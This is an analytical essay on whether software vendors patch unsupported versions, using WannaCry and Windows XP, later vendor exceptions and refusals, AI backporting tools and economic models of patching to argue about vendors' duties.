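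About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran XP on the day of the attack. Early reports suggested a much larger share. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Issues WanaCrypt Patch for Windows 8, XP* (2017), for example, repeated British press reports that about 90% of NHS care facilities still used it. That figure was a very poor guide to how many machines were at risk. The two figures could both be right, because a hospital with 5,000 newer PCs and one old scanner running XP counts as a facility that uses XP.

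Most of the NHS devices that the worm infected were running Windows 7 without the March patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch, but it could not force them to, and nobody was checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed.

NHS staff could have installed a free patch on their Windows 7 machines but didn't. No patch was available for the XP machines after the government stopped paying for support, and some of these were scanners that only their manufacturers could update. According to the auditors, a trust could have protected both groups of machines by controlling what its firewalls let in from the internet.

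### Whether Windows XP spread the worm

Within ten days of the WannaCry outbreak, two security companies had published figures that pointed to Windows 7, rather than XP, as the system that had spread the worm. It was reasonable to suspect XP on the first day, because the worm used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in newer systems but not in XP, and hospitals were known to have XP machines.

| Source | What it counted | Windows 7 | Windows XP |
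|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Attacks that its software blocked on customers' machines | 98.4% | Fewer than a dozen cases |
| BitSight | Systems in use at internet addresses the worm had reached | 67% | Part of an 18% share that includes Vista, 8 and 8.1 |
| NHS Digital | Infected devices in the NHS | Most | A minority |

Kaspersky's figure is the more dramatic of the two and is misquoted more often. Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* described it as the share of infected machines that ran Windows 7. But Computerworld pointed out that Kaspersky had counted attacks its software detected and stopped, so these machines were not infected. The count also covered only Kaspersky users, so it would include few attacks on XP if few of those users ran XP. It may also have missed attacks that crashed XP machines before WannaCry's own files arrived, because the antivirus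 program might have had nothing to detect.

Even so, a result so close to zero is hard to explain away. According to one market estimate cited by Computerworld, about 8% of Windows PCs ran XP at the time and about 53% ran Windows 7. If the worm had infected both equally well, Kaspersky should have seen about one XP infection for every seven on Windows 7, unless hardly any of its customers used XP. Raiu thought most of the few XP infections it did see came from researchers infecting their own test machines.

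BitSight, which rates companies' security, used a very different sample. It looked at which operating systems people normally used at more than 160,000 internet addresses that the worm had reached. One address can serve a whole office. Dahlberg warned in *How the Impact of WannaCry Ransomware Was Felt Around the World* that the figures therefore include healthy machines that shared an address with an infected one.

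BitSight gave Windows 10 a share of 15%, yet Microsoft reported that the attack code worked only on Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems. Most of those Windows 10 machines must have been uninfected computers on the same networks as infected ones. The same could be true of some of the Windows 7 and XP machines, so BitSight's data can't show what share of the infected computers ran each system. It does show that the worm mostly reached networks where people used Windows 7.

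Neither company counted a representative sample of infected computers. Their common finding is still believable because their counts were flawed in different ways and the NHS's own records match it.

Laboratory tests help explain the result. Kryptos Logic set up machines with four unpatched systems and let WannaCry attack them from an infected server. A Windows 7 machine became infected after several attempts, but an XP machine with Service Pack 2 did not. An XP machine with Service Pack 3 crashed at random, showing the blue screen Windows displays after a serious error, but was never infected.

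The testers then installed the DoublePulsar backdoor on the machines so that the worm no longer had to break in. Windows 7 became infected again and began to spread the worm. Both XP machines kept crashing and restarting. A British security company, MWR InfoSecurity, also found that XP crashed before the worm could spread.

These were small tests, and the first also failed to infect a Windows Server 2008 machine, although others had reported infections on that system. EternalBlue does not work every time, so a few failures in a laboratory can't prove that XP was immune. The second test is better evidence because it did not depend on EternalBlue working, and XP still crashed. Kaspersky's near-zero count from real attacks fits this result well.

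XP was not safe from WannaCry, however. When Kryptos Logic ran the program by hand on an XP machine, it installed itself and encrypted the files. Someone who opened an infected file on an XP computer could have lost everything on it. A crash is also harmful, particularly on a hospital machine that staff need at that moment, and Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry had probably caused many crashes that nobody traced to it. But apparently few XP machines passed the worm on.

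### What the patch could have achieved

The patch could have done very little against the first wave of WannaCry, because few XP machines were infected and MalwareTech had almost certainly activated the kill switch before Microsoft published it. The patch fixed the vulnerability that WannaCry exploited, but it could not decrypt files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

If Microsoft had given XP users the patch on 14 March, some of them would have avoided crashes, and a few might have kept their files. But there is little reason to think that this could have slowed WannaCry, because most victims ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released the patch on that date, and the tests suggest that XP machines could hardly pass the worm on.

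The patch was more useful against possible later attacks. WannaCry failed on XP because of how it used the NSA's code, but the flaw was still there, so a more careful programmer could have written a worm that worked on XP. In February 2018 the security researcher Sean Dillon adapted several of the leaked NSA tools to work on every version of Windows since Windows 2000. He published the code for authorized security testers, but criminals could use it too. The May patch fixed the flaws in XP that these tools needed.

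The kill switch couldn't be relied on for long either, because, as Kryptos Logic pointed out, anyone could remove it from the worm and release the result. Altered copies with different web addresses appeared within days, though they spread very little. In late June a much more destructive program appeared, a variant of the Petya ransomware that became known as NotPetya. Microsoft described how it reused some of WannaCry's methods of spreading. It also had others, so the patch would have blocked only one of its routes into an XP machine.

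The patch helped only if people installed it. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the page for the March update, explains that Vista and Server 2008 machines with automatic updating turned on would download and install it by themselves. For XP, Misner's post listed links, and owners had to hear about the patch, pick the right file for their edition and language, and run it. The file for ordinary 32-bit XP also required Service Pack 3, so anyone still on Service Pack 2 had to install that first.

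The people most likely to do this were professional administrators who still had some XP machines and read security news. A home user who had ignored three years of warnings about XP was much less likely to see the post. The Register criticized Microsoft but doubted that many owners of critical XP machines would have applied the patch whichever month it came out.

Many organisations are slow to install patches even when the vendor does nearly everything right. The Windows 7 patch was free, was available for 59 days before WannaCry, and installed automatically unless users had turned automatic updates off, yet many organisations had not installed it. According to Verizon's 2017 survey of data breaches, cited by Reuters, at least three months usually pass before half of organisations have installed a major security patch.

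Organisations can install patches much faster when someone takes charge, but most XP owners had nobody to do that for them. NHS England worked with the companies that ran general practices' computers over the weekend after the attack, and by the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 practices (44%) had installed the patches they needed.

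## When vendors patch unsupported versions and when they refuse

Microsoft called its WannaCry patch for Windows XP highly unusual, but it had released an emergency patch for XP before and did so again afterwards. Other vendors have also patched unsupported software, mostly to fix flaws that criminals were using or seemed likely to use soon. Some vendors have refused in very similar circumstances.

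### Three more exceptions for Windows XP

Microsoft made its first exception on 1 May 2014, 23 days after support for XP ended. Attackers were using a flaw in Internet Explorer that let a malicious web page run code on a visitor's computer. Microsoft included XP in the fix, saying it did so because support had ended so recently. It also thought people had exaggerated the danger, because it knew of very few attacks.

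In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, Microsoft released a larger batch of patches for XP and other unsupported systems. It cited a higher risk of destructive attacks by governments and their imitators. Some of the patches fixed flaws that other stolen NSA tools relied on, and some had previously gone only to customers with custom support. Microsoft said the release was not a change of policy.

Microsoft made its last exception on 14 May 2019, when it patched XP against BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a PC over a network. An attacker could exploit the flaw without a password or any action by the user, so a worm could have used it to spread. Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time. XP had been out of support for five years, and the cash-register edition that shared its code had lost support the month before. XP owners had to download and install the patch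 by hand. Criminals began using BlueKeep that autumn to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. No worm followed, but it is not known how much the XP patch contributed to that.

### Exceptions by other vendors

VMware makes software that lets one physical server do the work of many. In October 2023, it patched versions 6.5 and 6.7 of vCenter, the program that manages those servers, about a year after support for them ended. VMware said it released the patches because the flaw was critical and customers had no other way to protect themselves. It did not confirm that attackers were using the flaw until the following January. *The Backport Myth* (Bissett, 2026) lists the fix among many that vendors have made for old versions.

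In December 2023, the firewall maker Sophos saw attackers using a flaw from 2022 against firewalls that ran unsupported software. So it wrote a fix for some of those old versions and sent it automatically to every device that accepted such fixes. Unlike Windows XP owners in 2017, most Sophos owners didn't have to hear about the patch or find the right file.

A vendor that patches an unsupported version for one flaw may refuse to do so for the next. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes free software, fixed a notorious 2023 flaw in old versions of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. According to Bissett, it declined to do the same for a 2026 flaw. Fortinet, another firewall maker, backported fixes for its best-known flaws to unsupported versions 6.0 and 6.2 of its software. For a later flaw in versions 6.4 and 7.0, it told customers to move to a fixed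 release.

### SharePoint after 14 July 2026

Organisations use Microsoft's SharePoint Server to share documents from their own machines. Microsoft ended support for the 2016 and 2019 versions on 14 July 2026, the same day it released its monthly patches. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical vulnerabilities impacting Microsoft SharePoint Server* (2026), an alert published the next day, reported that attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws Microsoft had just fixed. It urged owners to install the fixes and then move to a supported version.

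There was little reason to expect more. Directions on Microsoft (2026) had written in January that Microsoft was "extremely unlikely" to postpone the date or sell Extended Security Updates for SharePoint. Stefan Gossner, a Microsoft engineer who runs a blog about SharePoint updates, replied "most likely not" when a reader asked whether patches for the 2019 version would continue (Gossner, 2026, *July 2026 CU for SharePoint Server 2019 is available for download*).

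Microsoft released another patch for each version. Its pages list 26 flaws fixed in the update for the 2019 version and 22 in the update for the 2016 version. The 2016 update also repairs two faults that the July update had caused, so it can't be one of the July patches under another name. Microsoft delivered both through its ordinary update service, and customers needed no special contract. Vulners' *Description of the security update for SharePoint Server 2019* (2026), an entry in an index of security notices, dates the 2019 update to 11 August, four weeks after support ended.

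Gossner explained in a reply on the same blog that Microsoft had many security fixes to ship for problems it had identified before support ended, and that August's update was expected to be the last. The September update covered only Subscription Edition, the current version, according to Collab365's *Microsoft ships September security update for SharePoint Server Subscription Edition* (2026). So Microsoft seems to have been finishing work it had already begun, which is a smaller concession than writing a new patch for XP five years after its support ended.

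One of the August fixes was for a SharePoint flaw that let a user who could log in run code on the server, as The Hacker News' *SharePoint Flaw Initially Listed as Spoofing by Microsoft Enables Authenticated RCE* (2026) reported on 22 September, when a researcher published the full details. Microsoft's advisory had described it as a moderate flaw that let an attacker impersonate someone else. Within a week CISA had reported attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits* (2026). Owners of the 2016 and 2019 versions who had installed the August update already had the fix. The researcher says that SharePoint 2013 has the same flaw, but support for that version ended in April 2023 and its owners got no fix.

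Some owners could not use the late patches. Several people who replied to Gossner's July post reported that updates since May had broken SharePoint's search, and a few had stayed on April's version or planned to go back to it. Gossner said there was no time to create a fix for the two old versions before support ended, and the August pages don't list a fix either. An emergency patch can therefore leave owners choosing between a security flaw and a broken feature, with no further update coming.

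Microsoft treated Exchange, its email server, differently. Support for Exchange 2016 and 2019 ended in October 2025, and later fixes went only to organisations enrolled in an extended update programme. SC Media's *Microsoft ends extended security updates for Exchange 2016 and 2019* (2026) reported that Microsoft had extended this programme once, by six months, and would not do so again. Microsoft released the final fixes in October 2026, according to EighTwOne's *Security Updates Exchange 2016-SE (Oct2026)* (2026). SharePoint customers could not buy into such a programme, so Microsoft could reach them only by giving the patches to everyone.

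### The endoflife.ai count

The best attempt to count how often vendors patch unsupported versions comes from endoflife.ai, a website that tracks end-of-support dates. In August 2026, Bissett compared those dates with CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The comparison produced 624 pairs, each with one flaw and one unsupported product it might affect. Bissett then checked the roughly 98 most plausible-seeming pairs by hand.

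A pair passed the test only if all of these were true:

1. CISA's catalogue lists the flaw as exploited.
2. The vendor's own advisory says that the old version has the flaw.
3. Support for that version has ended.
4. The vendor fixed the flaw only in supported versions.

Roughly 88% of the pairs failed. Bissett's main explanation is that vendors had quietly patched the old versions, and the article concludes that the end of support does not necessarily mean the end of patches.

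The count supports a weaker conclusion than that. A pair also failed if the vendor had sold the fix through paid extended support, which doesn't help users who haven't paid, or if nobody could establish whether the old version had the flaw. Adobe's advisories for its ColdFusion web software, for example, never mention unsupported versions. A fix on the last day of support counted as well, as with SharePoint in July, although a vendor that patches a product on its last supported day has made no exception. Bissett doesn't say how many pairs failed for each reason, so the 88% doesn't show how many free fixes vendors released after support ended.

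The count also includes only flaws that attackers have used, and vendors are probably most willing to patch those. Far more flaws never enter CISA's catalogue, and old versions may well get fixes for very few of them.

endoflife.ai also has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers to match readers with companies that sell extended support, though it says that those companies don't pay for placement. A high number of free fixes gives readers less reason to buy support, so the main result doesn't obviously serve that interest. The article's warning that patches after the end of support are a matter of "luck" serves it rather better. It is also a fair reading of the cases.

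### Refusals

The pairs that passed Bissett's test went into a public list, which had grown to 23 entries by early September. endoflife.ai's *Exploited & Unpatchable* (2026) removes an entry if the vendor later decides to release a patch.

Some vendors on the list keep to a published policy. JetBrains fixed a 2026 flaw in TeamCity, a tool for building software, in the two current lines but not in nine other affected lines, according to Bissett. Atlassian did not fix three exploited flaws in old lines of Confluence, its program for sharing documents. Other projects on the list, such as the mail server Exim, have no support policy and put fixes only in their newest release.

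VMware's refusal to patch ESXi 7.0, the software that runs its virtual machines, is the bluntest. Bissett quotes its advisory on a 2024 flaw as reading "No Patch Planned". VMware still supported ESXi 7.0 when it published the advisory in June 2024, since general support ran until October 2025, and it gave customers settings to change instead. The case is therefore a poor example of a vendor refusing to fix an unsupported product. Bissett's test is whether support has ended by now, so it doesn't separate refusals made before the end date from those made after it.

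Zimbra, which makes email server software, gradually stopped patching its old versions. Support for version 10.0 ended on 30 June 2025, but patches kept coming until November, so a customer could easily have concluded that the date didn't mean much. *Zimbra Stopped Backporting Without Saying So* (Bissett, 2026) uses the company's release posts to show that the patches then stopped without an announcement.

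On 20 July 2026 Zimbra fixed a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a mail server by sending it specially written messages. Poland's national cybersecurity team reported attacks on 17 August, and four days later CISA gave federal agencies until 24 August to deal with the flaw. Zimbra had released the fix only in version 10.1.20, so users of 10.0 and two older lines had no patch. They may not all have needed one, because the flaw affects only servers with an optional monitoring package, and Bissett acknowledges that no advisory lists the old lines as vulnerable.

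PaperCut, whose software manages office printers, publishes no end-of-support dates and decides case by case which versions to fix. In March 2024 it patched several old version lines at the same time. When attackers began using two new flaws in August 2026, it patched versions 24 to 26 and told everyone else to upgrade, according to *Exploited & Unpatchable*.

Bissett sees a trend towards refusal in cases like these. Fortinet, Apache and PaperCut have all become stricter, but three vendors are too few to establish a trend. Such a trend would make sense, because vendors now have many more flaws to fix in their current products.

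### What makes an exception more likely

| Case | Time since support ended | Attacks known when the vendor decided | What users of the old version got |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP, Internet Explorer flaw, 2014 | 23 days | Yes | Automatic patch |
| XP, BlueKeep, 2019 | 5 years | No | Patch to install by hand |
| vCenter 6.5 and 6.7, 2023 | 1 year | None confirmed | Patch |
| SharePoint 2016 and 2019, 2026 | 4 weeks | Yes, on other SharePoint flaws | Automatic patch |
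| Zimbra 10.0, 2026 | 13 months | None reported | Nothing |
| PHP 8.1, 2026 | 10 months | Yes | Source code only |

Vendors are clearly more likely to patch an unsupported version when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Active attacks explain why Sophos patched unsupported versions against a flaw it had fixed in newer software more than a year earlier. They aren't necessary, however, since Microsoft patched BlueKeep before anyone was known to have exploited it.

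A worm could exploit both BlueKeep and the WannaCry flaw. A worm that infects unsupported machines can then attack the vendor's paying customers, so the vendor has its own reasons to stop it. A browser flaw that requires each victim to open a web page is less likely to spread to them, but Microsoft still fixed one for XP in 2014, when support had only just ended and XP had a very large number of users.

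Refusing to patch software does more harm and embarrasses the vendor more when many people use it. But the number of users can't fully explain vendors' decisions. Many more people use Windows XP at home than run vCenter, which got a patch because its flaw was severe and had no workaround.

The work required for a fix probably matters as much as the danger. In May 2017 Microsoft had a finished XP patch that it had been giving to paying customers, and in August 2026 it was working on SharePoint fixes that it had started before support ended. Releasing a patch still takes testing and leads to support requests, but the vendor has already done the hard part. Zimbra may have had no earlier work to build on, since it had released nothing for version 10.0 in eight months.

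### PHP2Shell

The PHP project did not release new versions of its old branches in October 2026, even though those conditions suggested it would. Researchers had found two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. One corrupts memory when PHP runs out of it while handling a request. The other causes PHP to keep using memory it has already released, because some information survives from one request to the next.

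Details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, the day before the fixes came out, and Amazon's security team had logged a probe as early as 17 October, according to HeroDevs' *PHP End-of-Life Dates* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reported that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before there was a patch.

Many servers were also potentially vulnerable. A scan on 21 October found about 2.6 million internet services that reported a PHP version. About 1.9 million of them (73.5%) reported 8.1 or older, so most were apparently out of support, though support for 8.1 had ended less than ten months before. Some were probably safer than they looked because they ran copies with backported fixes.

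The project released new versions only of its four supported branches, 8.2 to 8.5. HeroDevs reports that PHP's security team also published minimal backports for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 as source code changes. Versions 7.3 and older got no backport. Someone who builds PHP from source could apply the changes, but most website owners install a ready-made package and would get the fix only if the package's supplier added it. Many accounts mention only the new releases. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) told a hosting company's customers that 8.1 and older had no patch from the project.

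PHP did not make a release even though attackers were exploiting the flaw, the attacks needed no action by the victim, well over a million servers were exposed and its own team had written a fix. The most likely explanation is that PHP relies heavily on volunteers and has no customers to lose. It would have had to build, test and maintain the release, and it knows that Linux companies and hosting firms can take the source code and do this work themselves.

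The source code PHP provided in 2026 was a concession compared with its earlier practice. In June 2024, it fixed another critical flaw in three supported branches but released nothing for 8.0 or the 7 series, even though attackers later exploited that flaw on a large scale, according to HeroDevs.

### Fixes from third parties

Users whose vendor refuses to patch can sometimes get a fix from someone else, most easily for open-source software. Red Hat backported a fix to PHP 5.3 in 2014, and *RHSA 2026:2799* (2026) shows that it was still fixing PHP 8.0 more than two years after the PHP project dropped support for that version.

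Other companies sell their own support for old PHP versions. Zend, a long-established PHP company, offers long-term versions. TuxCare publishes a tracker showing the status of individual flaws in PHP 7.3 and 7.4. HeroDevs sells patched copies of branches as old as 5.6 and says they include the PHP2Shell fixes, even in branches where the PHP project didn't backport them. HeroDevs's account of PHP's refusals also advertises this product, but Jadin, who doesn't sell one, agrees about which versions the project released.

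Third parties can't rebuild Windows in this way, because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. 0patch, a service run by a small Slovenian security company, works around this with "micropatches". Its engineers study the compiled program and write a few instructions to replace the faulty ones. 0patch software on the customer's computer then inserts them into the program's memory while it runs, so the files on disk don't change and the computer usually doesn't need to restart. 0patch has sold such fixes for Windows 7 and Windows 10 since Microsoft ended free support for each.

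A micropatch works well for a mistake that a few instructions can correct, such as a missing check on the length of a message, but much less well for a flaw in a program's basic design. 0patch also chooses which flaws to fix, and customers have to trust an outside company with deep access to their machines.

A hosting company can instead remove the old version. When the PHP2Shell fixes came out, Reclaim Hosting moved its managed sites running PHP 8.1 or older to 8.2, and had patched all its shared and managed servers within a day, according to Jadin. The site owners didn't have to do anything, though a site written for an older version might not run properly on 8.2. PHP 8.2 loses support at the end of 2026, so the sites will soon be on an unsupported version again.

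## Does a vendor owe a fix after support has ended?

After WannaCry, people disagreed about whether Microsoft had done Windows XP users a favour or had met an obligation two months late. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that companies like Microsoft should give up the idea that they can "abandon people using older software", according to MacSurfer. Two patching specialists told Computerworld that Microsoft owed those users nothing. Susan Bradley, a security consultant, said the support dates were clear and customers could buy more support. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, compared an old platform to a sea anchor, which drags in the water and slows a ship.

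The argument for a duty has four premises:

1. The flaw is the vendor's own work.
2. Only the vendor can readily mend it.
3. The flaw may hurt people who never chose the product.
4. A fix costs little compared with the harm it would prevent.

If all four are true, the vendor ought to fix the flaw even though support has ended. This is only a moral claim. Roberts thought the legal case against Microsoft was feeble even if the moral case was strong.

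### Whose mistake it is

Microsoft's programmers wrote the faulty code that WannaCry exploited, and users could not have prevented the mistake. Roberts compares Microsoft with car companies, which have faced huge legal claims over faulty ignition switches. Most people would expect a car company to act on a dangerous switch even after the warranty had run out.

One objection is that flaws are unavoidable and buyers know it. Jennifer Granick, a law professor at Stanford, told Roberts that it was unreasonable to make Microsoft liable for everything an attacker could do with the 50 million lines of code in Windows 10. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin adds in *Security Costs Money. So – Who Pays?* (2017) that nobody ever finds the last bug in a complex program, and that patches introduce new bugs. On this view, XP's buyers got the product they paid for, with patches until an announced date,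 and Microsoft would have charged more if it had promised patches forever.

Granick's point counts against making Microsoft pay damages, but a vendor can owe a repair without having been careless. A builder who learns that one of their balconies may collapse should tell the residents, even if they built it well. The point about price is stronger. It doesn't fit XP perfectly, because Microsoft set the 2014 date for the home editions only in 2007, too late for someone who bought XP in 2001 to take it into account. But that buyer has little reason to complain, since they got more years of patches than Microsoft had first promised. A better reply is that only the people who agreed to a price are bound by it, and a patient who lost an appointment to WannaCry had bought nothing from Microsoft.

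### Who can mend it

Eben Moglen, a Columbia law professor whom Roberts quotes, calls closed software an "unsafe building material". Outsiders can't inspect it properly or repair any dangerous faults they find. Microsoft has the source code for Windows and the engineers who understand it.

However, other companies can sometimes provide fixes when the vendor no longer does. Google stopped patching AngularJS, a toolkit for building web applications, at the end of 2021, and owners of AngularJS applications had no newer version they could simply install. According to Bissett (2026), in *AngularJS End of Life & Support Options*, these owners can move to a different toolkit or buy patches from another company. AngularJS is open-source, so other companies could base their patches on Google's code.

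Taking over closed software is much harder. Bellovin explains that newcomers need a long time to learn a large program, and that they need both its source code and its build environment, which is all the tools that turn the code into a working product. A vendor would have to deposit all of this with a trusted third party while it was still in business.

So usually only the vendor can readily fix closed software, while others can often readily fix open-source software. A vendor could also make it easier for others to fix its old software by publishing the code. Jeremiah Grossman of the security company SentinelOne told Roberts that Microsoft had done all that anyone could reasonably expect, but suggested that governments might compel vendors to release the code of critical products when support ends. Attackers could read that code too, and XP shares many flaws with later versions of Windows,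 so publishing its code might endanger users of supported systems.

### Who gets hurt

Tufekci's examples of WannaCry's victims were sick children in diverted ambulances and heart patients turned away from surgery. None of them had decided to run old software or leave new software unpatched.

The usual objection is that the hospitals are to blame because they had years to move. *Microsoft's Response to WannaCrypt* (Lin, 2017) compares patching to washing your hands before a meal. An administrator who saves money by staying on an old system has been lucky, like someone who has never washed their hands and never fallen ill. Lin at first believed that WannaCry exploited a weakness specific to XP. After learning of Kaspersky's evidence that it mostly hit Windows 7, Lin added a note but kept the advice, which applies to both systems.

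Lin shows that owners share the responsibility, but the vendor remains responsible too. Two parties can owe the same person help, and if one of them fails, the person is still in danger. The owner's duty comes first, because the owner chose the machine, knows what depends on it and can disconnect it. Some owners have better excuses than others, because they may have had no other system to move to despite years of notice. Goettl, who thought Microsoft owed nothing, also said that some businesses rely on custom software whose maker no longer exists and which runs only on an old system.

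### What a fix costs

Bellovin's formula for the cost of support is *n* × *s*, where *s* is the dollars spent per year and *n* is the number of years support lasts after the ordinary period. An office PC may last five or six years, but a car can last for decades. Without a limit on *n*, the cost has no limit either. Microsoft might be able to afford that, but a small developer might not, and the engineers who do the work can't spend the same hours on the current version.

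This argument is good against endless support but much weaker against a single emergency patch. The Register called the flaw behind WannaCry trivial and thought Microsoft could easily have adapted the fix from Windows 8 to XP.

Ars Technica's *Microsoft's decision to patch Windows XP is a mistake* (2014) argued that if one Internet Explorer flaw deserved a fix on XP after support ended, so did all the others. The browser had needed security fixes in 11 of the previous 12 monthly releases, and most of its future flaws would affect XP too. But a vendor can set a high bar for exceptions, such as fixing only flaws that a worm could use. Microsoft made four exceptions for XP in the five years after support ended, so it was evidently able to limit them.

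AI tools may reduce the cost of a fix further. When Yang and colleagues compared backporting tools, the best one, PortGPT, averaged 2.2 minutes and $0.38 per backport. They also ran the tools on 45 backports for which they had a working attack on the unpatched program. In 36 cases, PortGPT's patch stopped the attack and the program still passed its developers' tests. A general coding agent that used the same AI model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 17. These 45 may not be typical, because the researchers could include only programs they could build and test.

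Some backports still need an engineer. In a sample of 120 failed attempts at harder backports, the tools put the fix in the wrong place or wrote a malformed patch 45% of the time. In another 39%, they changed only some of the functions that needed to change together. Every tool failed on patches longer than 500 lines. When PortGPT could see its test results and try again, its score rose from 36 to 37.

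*BackportBench* tested AI agents and older methods on 202 backports in Python, Java and JavaScript. The agents again did better, particularly when the fix needed restructuring. *BackportBench* also examined 619 backports made by developers. Of these, 91.9% changed the same files as the original fix, so most were probably fairly simple. But this may be because maintainers skip the harder fixes.

Newer models can sometimes write a better patch than the vendor did. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found mistakes in several official patches. One 2022 patch blocked the reported break-in but could also lock out the rightful owner of a record, because it treated a position in a list as a true-or-false value. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a patch that avoided this mistake. The models were repairing current code, not backporting fixes, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's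 scores understate what vendors can do now.

A vendor can spend $0.38 on a patch that might work, but it must still check that the patch doesn't break other programs, and it must have kept a working build environment for the old version. Cheap AI backporting also makes it harder to argue that only the vendor can help, because anyone with the source code can use the same tools. AI therefore does more to strengthen the case for a duty on Microsoft, whose code is closed, than for one on the PHP project, whose code is open.

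### Four duties and five hard cases

A vendor might owe any of four things, and they differ enormously in cost.

| Duty | What the vendor does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| To warn | Announces which old versions have the flaw and how to reduce the danger | Some investigation and a public notice |
| To release | Gives everyone a fix that it has already made | Distribution, users' questions and lost sales of paid support |
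| To make | Writes and tests a new fix for the old version | Engineers' time |
| To keep supporting | Fixes serious flaws for further years | A permanent team |

The duty to warn is the easiest to defend. The vendor usually knows better than anyone whether the old code has the flaw, and attackers can often work that out from the newer version's patch anyway. Adobe's notices about ColdFusion never mention unsupported versions, so they don't meet even this standard.

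The case for a duty to release a fix is strongest when the vendor has already finished it and gives it only to paying customers, as Microsoft did with the XP patch until WannaCry. The vendor can object that those customers funded the fix, and that if it gives fixes away, fewer people will pay and it will write fewer fixes. But the customers bought a full year of fixes, and giving away one doesn't affect the rest. To protect its sales, the vendor can hold back ordinary fixes and release only the few that would stop a worm. Microsoft should have released the XP patch by 14 April 2017 at the latest, when the Shadow Brokers published a tool for attacking the flaw it fixed.

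If a fix needs six months' work, a duty to make it is plausible only if the danger will last and owners have no other protection. The engineers would have to leave other work, and the fix might arrive too late. WannaCry appeared only four weeks after the leak. Some weaknesses also can't be patched at any reasonable price because, as Bellovin points out, a large improvement in security generally requires a new design. The vendor would do more good by warning people at once and explaining how to block the attack, for instance by switching off the faulty feature.

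Bradley's answer seems right when the user alone bears the risk. A hobbyist who keeps an XP machine to play old games, knows that support has ended and stores nothing important on it has accepted the risk, and the vendor owes a warning at most. This holds only if the machine is offline or well isolated, since criminals can use a connected one to attack other people.

A hospital may have made the same choice as the hobbyist, but its patients bear much of the risk. The case for releasing or making a fix is therefore stronger, though a Windows patch may not help if only the manufacturer can update the hospital's scanner. The manufacturer sold a machine that it expected to outlast the operating system inside it, so the case that it owes continuing support is stronger than the case that Microsoft does. Microsoft employs people who can patch XP, but Schneier, in *Is Continuing to Patch Windows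 XP a Mistake?*, expects the problem to get worse as more household devices contain computers, because nobody will be able to patch a 16-year-old thermostat.

A vendor can have a duty to keep supporting a product because it promised to, or because it sold the product for a use that would obviously outlast the support period. A single dangerous flaw isn't enough to create that duty. Others could share the cost. Bellovin suggests a public fund like the one that cleans up toxic waste sites in the United States, and Roberts suggests a trust like those asbestos companies set up to deal with past mistakes.

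Someone with an unlicensed copy has paid the vendor nothing and has little claim to a fix. But a worm spreads just as well from an unlicensed machine, so other people benefit if its owner can install the patch. Whether the vendor should allow this depends partly on how many people would then stop buying licences.

### The economic models

The economists Terrence August and Tunay Tunca have modelled both unlicensed copies and the more general problem of people who don't install patches. August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, assume that patching costs users time and money, and that each unpatched user makes the network more dangerous for everyone else. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, give the details of a later model in the same family. Leaving out attacks that don't depend on the number of unpatched users, someone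 who doesn't patch can expect to lose:

*π* × *u* × *α* × *v*

Here *π* is the chance that an attack appears, *u* is the share of people who use the software unpatched, *v* is what the software is worth to this user, and *α* is the share of that value a successful attack would destroy. The user patches only if the expected loss is greater than the cost of patching. August and colleagues cite studies that put this cost at around $1,000 per server for organisations, mostly for staff time.

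The people who value the software least are the first to skip the patch, because they have the least to lose, but each of them endangers others as much as any other unpatched user does. As more people patch, *u* falls, so the remaining users have less reason to patch.

August and Tunca compared four policies: leaving users alone, making patches mandatory, paying users to install them, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software with a high risk of attack and costly patching, paying users worked best for both the vendor and society. When either the risk of attack or the cost of patching was low, leaving users alone worked best. For free software, a tax usually worked best. Tunca explained in Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches* that a tax could drive away casual users, who are the least likely to patch. Tunca advised vendors to make patches easier to install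 and more reliable.

Paid extended support does the opposite of paying people to patch, because it adds a fee to the existing cost of patching. That seems a bad policy in this model, but the model has no newer version for people to move to, so it omits the main argument for the fee, that it encourages people to upgrade.

August and Tunca (2008), in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, asked whether a vendor should let people with unlicensed copies install security patches. An unpatched copy is less attractive to use, so withholding patches can push people to buy a licence, but it also leaves more vulnerable machines on the network. They found that:

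- If patching is cheap enough, the vendor makes the most profit by giving patches to everyone.
- If many people are inclined to use unlicensed copies, or the risk of attack is high and enforcement against copying is weak, the vendor profits by withholding patches.
- A vendor can withhold patches as a substitute for making its software more secure, which can leave society much worse off.
- Giving patches to everyone can be best for society when enforcement is weak, but withholding them can be best when enforcement is strong.

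In a later model, hackers also decide how much effort to make. *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution* found that withholding patches can then lead to more unlicensed copies. The licensed version becomes so much better than the copied one that the vendor can raise its price, and fewer people buy it.

A vendor can leave both owners of unsupported versions and users of unlicensed copies unpatched in the hope that they will buy something. It has a weaker excuse for doing this to the owners, who have already paid once. None of these models can prove that a vendor has a duty to provide a fix, but August and Tunca show why the vendor's profits are a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

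### Does rescue teach people not to upgrade?

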